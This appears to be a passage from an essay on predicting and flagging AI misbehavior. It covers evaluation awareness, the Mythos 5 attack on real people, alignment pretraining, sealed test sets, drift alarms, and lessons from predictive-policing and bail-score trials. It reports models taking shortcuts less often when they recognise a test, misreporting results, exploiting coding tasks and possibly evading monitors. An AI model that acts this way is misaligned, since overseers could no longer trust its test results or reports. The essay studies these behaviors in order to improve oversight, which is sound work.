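A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice began the prompt with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

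Those two rates could produce a false improvement. Suppose a later model took the shortcut in 34% of runs when it didn't suspect a test and in 7% when it did, and recognized half of all tests without any hint. Its measured rate would be 20.5%. The developer would report that shortcuts had fallen by 40%, but customers would notice no difference because their runs aren't tests.

Awareness doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it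 the correct purpose or an incorrect one moved the results a long way in opposite directions. This may also explain the drop for Fable 5.2, because the added line told the model what the benchmark measured.

A forecaster can't subtract a fixed amount for evaluation awareness, because the same adjustment could make the forecast too low for one model and too high for another. The forecaster has to estimate the correction for each model by comparing its behavior in tests with its behavior in real use.

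If a model misbehaves in a test that it recognized as a test, the result still counts as evidence. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results for other companies' models and advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

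### When accounts of misbehavior become training text

Language models learn from text that includes news about AI, science fiction and safety research. If most of the text about AI describes systems that deceive people, a model told that it is an AI assistant might imitate them. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. If it happens, publishing a flag could make later models more likely to misbehave.

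Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four small models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text after the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines badly, about 9% of the total. The other two learned from the ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, such as news stories, research papers and film plots. These documents showed AI systems facing a high-stakes choice and misbehaving for one model, or behaving well for the other.

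The researchers then gave each model questions with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. They based some questions on articles and the rest on textbooks. The artificial documents described situations similar to those in the article-based questions, but the researchers kept the situations in the textbook-based questions out of the documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
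|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is impressive, particularly on the textbook questions. Much of the effect remained after all four models had the same further training in following instructions and in safety. When both had instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%.

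The evidence that stories of misbehavior do harm is much weaker. The stories raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. A model that guessed between the two options would score 50%, so 51% is weak evidence of bad character. After the further training, the model with the bad stories chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did, perhaps because the training had clearer behavior to correct. Tice and colleagues did find that adding such text in some other ways had lasting bad effects. Removing discussion of AI helped, but the filter also removed neutral and favorable discussion, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of accounts of misbehavior. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is very different from working as an agent for a day.

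Developers can respond to these results by adding accounts of good behavior to the training text. Keeping incidents secret would be a worse response, because outsiders need published accounts of them to check a developer's claims. Publishing a test's exact prompts carries a separate risk, because later models may learn to recognize the test. A developer can publish the definition, the rates and a few examples, and keep the other prompts private.

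### Upkeep

A safety team should keep a separate record for each version of a model, and start a new one when the developer changes its instructions or tools. Pooling the versions would hide the changes the team needs to see. The record should note the date at which the model's training text ends and which flagged behaviors the developer trained against, because results on those behaviors deserve the most suspicion. It should also include how often the model appears to recognize that it is being tested. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that developers don't routinely track many of the properties on which oversight depends, so some could disappear unnoticed.

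Every predictor also needs an expiry date. A new model version or new training against a flagged behavior should end its validity at once. Otherwise the team can work out a date from past drift. If predicted and observed rates have tended to move apart by a factor $g$ each month, and the team can tolerate an error of a factor $T$, the predictor lasts about

$$\frac{\log T}{\log g}$$

months. With drift of 10% a month and a tolerance of 1.5, that is a little over four months. The formula assumes steady drift in one direction, and a sudden change can make a predictor useless in a day, so an expiry date doesn't replace monitoring.

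Some tests have to stay out of training. The developer can divide its tests at random into an open set, which the people who train the model may use, and a sealed set, which they never see. Suppose that after training, the misbehavior rate falls from 20% to 4% on the open set but only from 20% to 15% on the sealed set. Most of the improvement on the open set then came from learning those particular tests. The sealed set has to be large, because telling 15% from 20% reliably takes about 900 runs of each version of the model. If the developer repeatedly chooses whichever model does best on the sealed tests, it is training on them indirectly, so it needs to write new ones from time to time.

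For calibration drift, the team compares the number of bad deployments with the number that the scores predicted. If deployment $i$ has a predicted risk $p_i$ and $O$ deployments misbehave, the gap in standard deviations is

$$\frac{O-\sum_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}.$$

An alarm is commonly set at three standard deviations above the expected count. With 500 new deployments a month and a predicted risk of 2% each, the team expects 10 bad ones, and the alarm goes off at 20 or more. If the true rate doubles to 4%, one month's count has only about an even chance of setting off the alarm. A three-month total has about a 96% chance under the same rule, so the team should watch both. Failures that share a cause make the counts much more variable. A correlation of 0.01 between deployments would raise the monthly limit from 20 to about 33.

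The predicted risks in this formula must allow for whatever fix the team applied, or every successful fix will look like drift. The team should also rerun its grader regularly on a fixed set of transcripts that people have labeled, since a change in the grader can set off the alarm or hide a real problem. An unexpectedly low count should be investigated too, because it may mean that the model is misbehaving less or that it has learned to avoid the monitor.

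### Improvement or adaptation

When a rate falls, these checks help to show whether the model got better or only got better at the test:

| Check | If the model improved | If it adapted to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed tests in an unfamiliar format | Rate falls about as much as on open tests | Rate falls much less |
| Telling the model what the test measures | Rate hardly changes | Rate drops sharply |
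| Real traffic, with the same grader | Rate falls too | Rate stays about the same |
| Customer complaints about the behavior | Become rarer | Continue as before |
| Related behavior that nobody trained against | Falls or stays the same | Stays the same or rises |

Real traffic is the best of these checks for common behavior, because it measures the behavior that was forecast. The second check takes little effort and works before release, but it is easy to misread. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut about as often whether or not it knew about the benchmark, which makes its test results informative but doesn't show that it behaved well.

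Fable 5.2 illustrates the last row. It took almost no shortcuts in most of peralice's trap environments, far fewer than any other model. But it misreported the numbers its solutions used and exploited weaknesses in a coding task that wasn't built as a trap. peralice's impression was that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5. A predictor based on the traps alone would have greatly overstated the improvement.

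The table omits silence in the model's reasoning because, as the falsified logs showed, it fits both explanations. Outsiders can help where the company's own staff have an interest in a favorable answer. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Transluce staff work on site for six weeks and examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

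Rare, severe misbehavior is the hardest case, because real traffic and complaints will contain too few examples to show whether the new model still misbehaves this way. If the sealed and open tests give different results for such behavior, the developer should keep the precautions that the old flag justified, even though the new model passes the test that led to the flag.

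## Testing whether flagging reduces harm

A predictor can stay accurate through every new version of a model and still prevent nothing, because someone has to act on the flag and the action has to work. The share of all misbehavior that a flagging program prevents is

$$Se\times c\times e,$$

where $Se$ is the predictor's sensitivity, $c$ is the share of its correct flags that staff act on, and $e$ is the share of misbehavior that the response prevents when they do. If a predictor catches 80% of misbehaving deployments, staff act on half of those flags, and the response works half the time, the program prevents 20% of misbehavior. A perfect predictor would raise that only to 25%, while acting on every flag would raise it to 40%. If the response makes things worse, $e$ is negative, and catching more cases does more harm.

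A score can also predict well without helping anyone choose a response. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for improving it. For example, a customer's industry might predict well whether a coding agent will misreport its work. Checking whether the agent can run the customer's tests might predict less well, but the team would learn what to repair.

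The field trials come from criminal justice. Their effect sizes don't carry over to AI, but flagging AI systems could fail in the same ways those programs did.

### Patrols in predicted places

The Los Angeles trial, which also provided the evidence on the racial mix of arrests, covered 510 test days across three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map made by either PredPol's algorithm or human analysts, chosen at random. The two kinds of map looked identical, and officers didn't know about the random choice.

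The algorithm predicted crime better than the analyst did. In one division, Mohler and colleagues scored each method on the days when officers were using the other method's map. The algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of the crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%.

The best-known result is an estimate that average patrols in the squares marked by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4% compared with no patrols there. It comes from a regression that found less crime on days when officers spent more time in the squares. The lottery assigned maps but did not set patrol time. Officers went to the squares when they had time to spare, and they probably had less of it on days with more crime, so the same pattern could appear even if patrols deterred nobody. The regression also gave a smaller, non-significant reduction for the analysts' maps, and the two estimates differ by less than one standard error.

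The lottery allows a simpler comparison, which can be calculated from the published counts of burglary, car theft and theft from cars:

| Division | Crimes per day, algorithm's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

Crime was about 1% lower on the algorithm's days. If crimes occur independently, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7% lower to 5% higher. The regression implies a difference of about 4%, which would have taken around five times as many days to detect reliably. The trial therefore shows that the algorithm predicted crime better, but not that using it reduced crime. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to program evaluations, nevertheless describes the 7.4% as a reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

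The paper discloses that Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol and that three of the other five authors sat on its board. The remaining two worked for the police forces that took part. These ties are a good reason to want an independent replication, though they don't invalidate the random assignment.

*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by the research organization RAND, describes an independent test of another system in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. Three police districts received maps of blocks where a statistical model predicted property crime over the next month, while three similar districts used maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols.

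RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions. With only six districts, the trial could have missed a real effect. The districts also didn't carry out the plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on a common strategy, and the hours officers devoted to the program fell by more than 60%.

In the first four months, property crime in two of the three districts fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts. Those two shared a commander, who assigned patrol cars that didn't have to answer routine calls. The third district's cars did, and its crime rate didn't change significantly. This is promising, but RAND warns that there were too few cases to show whether the strategy caused the drop. The predictions may also have added little, since the predicted hot spots hardly changed from month to month.

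Simple predictions can be enough when the response is strong. In a Philadelphia experiment that Mohler and colleagues cite, police ranked places by their crime counts over the previous three years and sent foot patrols to a random half of the top 120 for 16 hours a day, five days a week. Those places had 23% less crime than the other half. In Los Angeles, each square got about half an hour of patrol a day. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Philadelphia tested extra patrols against none, while Los Angeles tested two ways of placing the same patrols.

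### A list of people at risk

In March 2013 Chicago's police gave district commanders a list of 426 people whom a statistical model, adjusted by police staff, had identified as at high risk of gun violence. The model counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a victim. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared the people on the list with similar people who weren't on it. The police had refused to choose at random, so unrecorded differences between the groups could have affected the results.

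People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed over the next year. They were 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this figure is based on only nine arrests. The police told the researchers that they had used the list to look for suspects after shootings, so people on it may have been arrested more often because detectives were checking them, even if they were no more likely to have shot someone.

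The prediction and the response were both weak. Only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list, so even a response that saved every listed person would have cut homicides by less than 1%. Commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names. In about two-thirds of the presentations that researchers observed at police performance meetings, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts told officers to make more contact with the people on it. The list's developers later reported much better predictions, but police would still have needed a plan for acting on them.

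Homicides in Chicago were already falling before the list appeared, so a less careful evaluation could have credited the list with the decline. The city had about four fewer homicides a month after the list appeared than the earlier trend predicted. But when Saunders and colleagues repeated the analysis with false start dates in each of the six preceding months, they found an even larger drop every time.

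### A risk score for the judge

The best-designed of these trials tested the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses age and criminal history to estimate whether people will miss court or commit a new crime if released before trial, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation about bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that judges saw the assessment only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order and prosecutors couldn't see them in advance, so nobody could choose which group a case went into.

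Among the first 1,891 cases, judges required cash bail in about 26% of those with the assessment and 25% of those without it. In the full results, judges' decisions shifted modestly toward its recommendations. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that judges released 45% of people with the second-highest score for new crime without cash bail when they saw the assessment, and 58% when they didn't.

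That shift had no detectable effect on outcomes. About 28% of people in the first group and 27% in the second were accused of a new crime. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either. The disappointing result is more credible because the foundation that paid to develop the score, Arnold Ventures, also helped fund the research.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations: the score didn't separate risky people from safe ones well in that county, and bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave if released without cash bail but behave if they had to pay a small amount. Even a perfect risk score wouldn't identify those people, because it would also give high scores to people who will miss court whatever the judge decides.

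Judges went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used the interim data to show that seeing the recommendation didn't make judges' decisions more accurate, and that following it automatically would have made them worse by imposing more unnecessary bail.

Studies elsewhere found that scores can change decisions, at least briefly. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examined a Texas county that abruptly introduced a score. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5% without an increase in violent crime, but the effect disappeared within two months. *Effects of pretrial risk assessments on release decisions and misconduct outcomes* (Lowder, 2021) matched 2,631 assessed defendants with others who weren't assessed, and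 found slightly more re-arrests among those assessed. Neither study was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the Dane County trial.

### Which part failed

| Program | What followed a flag | Prediction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Half an hour of patrol per square per day | Better than the analysts' | Too light for this trial to detect a benefit |
| Shreveport | Overtime patrols | Perhaps no better than a map of past crimes | Uneven, and faded over time |
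| Chicago | More contact with police | Missed 402 of 405 victims | Almost no plan |
| Dane County | A judge could change bail | Separated risks poorly | Bail deterred few people |

Of the four programs, only the one in Los Angeles clearly demonstrated better prediction, and there the response was the same under both methods. The other three had problems with both prediction and response. Improving only the predictor would probably have produced disappointing results in all four. The Shreveport and Los Angeles studies were too small to rule out useful effects, so these results don't show that predictive programs can never work. Even R Street supports predictive policing only if the tools are confirmed to work.

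### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make a broader argument. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them on that basis. Its developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues argue that it fails on those terms, because a recurring set of flaws cancels the promised benefits and better technology can't easily fix them. They collected 387 reports, articles and other documents, and tested seven objections on eight important applications. The table applies the same objections to AI deployments:

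| Objection | Does it apply to AI deployments? |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Yes, until a trial shows that the response works |
| Recorded outcomes differ from the ones that matter | Yes, but a developer can grade saved transcripts again |
| Training data differ from the setting of use | Yes, especially when a new model arrives every few months |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Less, because a developer can rerun a model many times |
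| Software can't remove unequal performance between groups | Yes, for instance where graders read some languages badly |
| Letting people contest decisions makes the system less efficient | Less, because a new test can often settle a dispute |
| People change their behavior in response to the predictor | Yes, because training against a test can teach a model to recognize it |

Five of the seven objections apply largely unchanged. The moral case is weaker, since a deployment has no right to individual treatment.

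A safety team that can review only 50 of 1,000 deployments has to predict which ones need it, whether with a score or by intuition. Intuition can be very poor, as it was among the police officers in Manchester. This is a good reason to compare a score with the judgment it would replace, but the score may do worse, as it did against the judges in Dane County.

Promoters of the Public Safety Assessment reply that it predicts consistently. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research* argues that the agreement among many validation studies should give courts confidence that the score can contribute to better decisions. These studies can show that the score predicts outcomes well, but good predictions may not lead to good decisions, and validation doesn't test whether they do. OpenAI's published checks of its forecasts likewise don't test whether acting on the forecasts reduced AI misbehavior.

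Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system should be considered illegitimate by default unless its developer can explain how it avoids the flaws. This rule is sensible for blocking or long delays, but too strict for reading some extra logs, because reading them provides the evidence needed to judge the predictor.

### A trial for AI deployments

Suppose a developer requires human approval for risky actions by coding agents when a deployment's predicted risk is at least 2%, and wants to know whether this reduces misbehavior. It could require approval in a randomly chosen half of the deployments with a predicted risk between 1% and 4%. If the developer set the cutoff by weighing the harm of misbehavior against the burden of approval, neither choice is clearly worse near the cutoff, so it isn't knowingly withholding a valuable protection. Deployments with much higher predicted risk would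 all require approval, so the result might not hold for them.

If one customer runs several deployments, they should all go into the same group, because the customer's staff may apply what they learn from one to the others.

Auditors should then measure misbehavior without knowing the scores or which deployments were in which group. In Chicago, the police who recorded arrests for shootings also had the list, which could have biased the results. The auditors should examine equal samples of work from both groups. If the response to a flag is extra logging, they must ignore the extra logs, or the group with more logging will appear to misbehave more. Transcripts may show the approval step, so the developer should remove signs of it before the auditors see the actions that the agent attempted and completed.

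The developer should count every deployment in the group the lottery assigned it to, even if staff forgot the approval step. Otherwise the comparison could favor customers who are careful in other ways. The developer should also find out what happened to customers who left. If they moved their agents to another company's model, any harm there still counts against the program.

This lottery tests the approval step. To test the score, the developer needs two groups of customers, with the same number of approval requirements for each group. The developer assigns the requirements to deployments by score in one group and by a simple rule based on two facts about each deployment in the other. The auditors then compare misbehavior between the groups, counting all deployments, flagged or not.

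Before starting, the developer should publish the outcome it will measure, the range of scores, the number of deployments, the analysis and the trial's end date. Readers could then tell whether a result like Shreveport's 35% drop came from a planned test or was something researchers noticed afterward. The developer should also say what it will do after each possible result. In January 2020, Dane County began giving judges the assessment in every assessed case (MDRC, 2023), four years before the final report found no benefit.

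### How many cases the trial needs

Let $p_1$ be the rate of misbehavior without the response and $p_2$ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The table gives the result for several trials:

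| Trial | Cases in each group |
|---|---|
| Response halves a 2% rate | 2,300 |
| Same, but auditors wrongly label 1% of good cases as bad | 3,900 |
| Same as the first row, but staff carry out only half of the responses | 10,800 |
| Score lowers the rate from 2% to 1.4%, simple rule to 1.6% | 58,000 |
| Response halves a rate of 4.6 per 100,000 | 1 million |

When misbehavior is rare, the formula for the number of cases needed to detect a halving of its rate simplifies to about $47/p_1$ per group. The trial therefore needs enough cases to produce about 47 failures in the untreated group, however rare failures are.

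If staff carry out only half of the planned responses, the average effect is half as large and the trial needs more than four times as many cases. A developer should therefore run a short pilot to check that staff follow the plan. Comparing a score with a decent simple rule is even harder, because both prevent some misbehavior and the trial has to detect the small difference between them.

A million cases may be feasible if each is a turn in a conversation, since a popular chatbot quickly produces that many. But turns within a deployment are related, so each provides less information than an independent case would. Deployments that share weights have the same problem. With 1,000 turns per deployment and a correlation of only 0.001 between turns in the same deployment, the trial needs about 2 million turns in each group. Adding deployments helps more than collecting more turns from the same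 ones. The developer should also balance the groups by model, so that a flaw shared by every copy of a model affects both groups about equally.

### Harms too rare for any trial

To test whether a response halves the rate of a failure that occurs in 1 of 10 million conversations, a developer would need about 470 million conversations with the response and as many without it. If the failure could kill people, leaving half of the conversations unprotected would also be indefensible. The developer can still test each part of the program separately.

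A flagging program can stage attempts at the harm in a sealed copy of the system and count how many the predictor flags. It can also run unannounced drills to see whether staff act on a flag in time, then let the staged attempts continue and count how many the safeguard stops. If the predictor flags 90% of the attempts, staff respond in time to 95% of those flags, and the safeguard stops 80% of the attempts that staff respond to, the program stops about 68% of staged attempts. Like other results from staged cases, that figure is probably optimistic.

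When a harm is rare, an ordinary trial can sometimes test whether a safeguard reduces a more common step that leads to it. For example, an agent can't steal money from an account it can't open, so the developer could measure how often agents try to use passwords they weren't given. If 2% do, a trial with 2,300 deployments in each group could show whether a safeguard halves that rate. It wouldn't show that thefts also halve, because the remaining attempts might be the most dangerous ones. The best steps to measure are those the harm requires, since preventing such a step every time would prevent the harm.

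The developer can also calculate how well a safeguard would have to work to be worth its cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 billion and the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 per deployment. The expected loss is then $10,000 per deployment, so a safeguard that costs $500 per deployment has to prevent at least 5% of catastrophes. One that stops half of staged attempts would meet that threshold even if it worked only a tenth as well against real ones. The 1 in 100,000 is a guess, so the developer should repeat the calculation with other values. At 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is only $100, and even a perfect safeguard wouldn't be worth $500.
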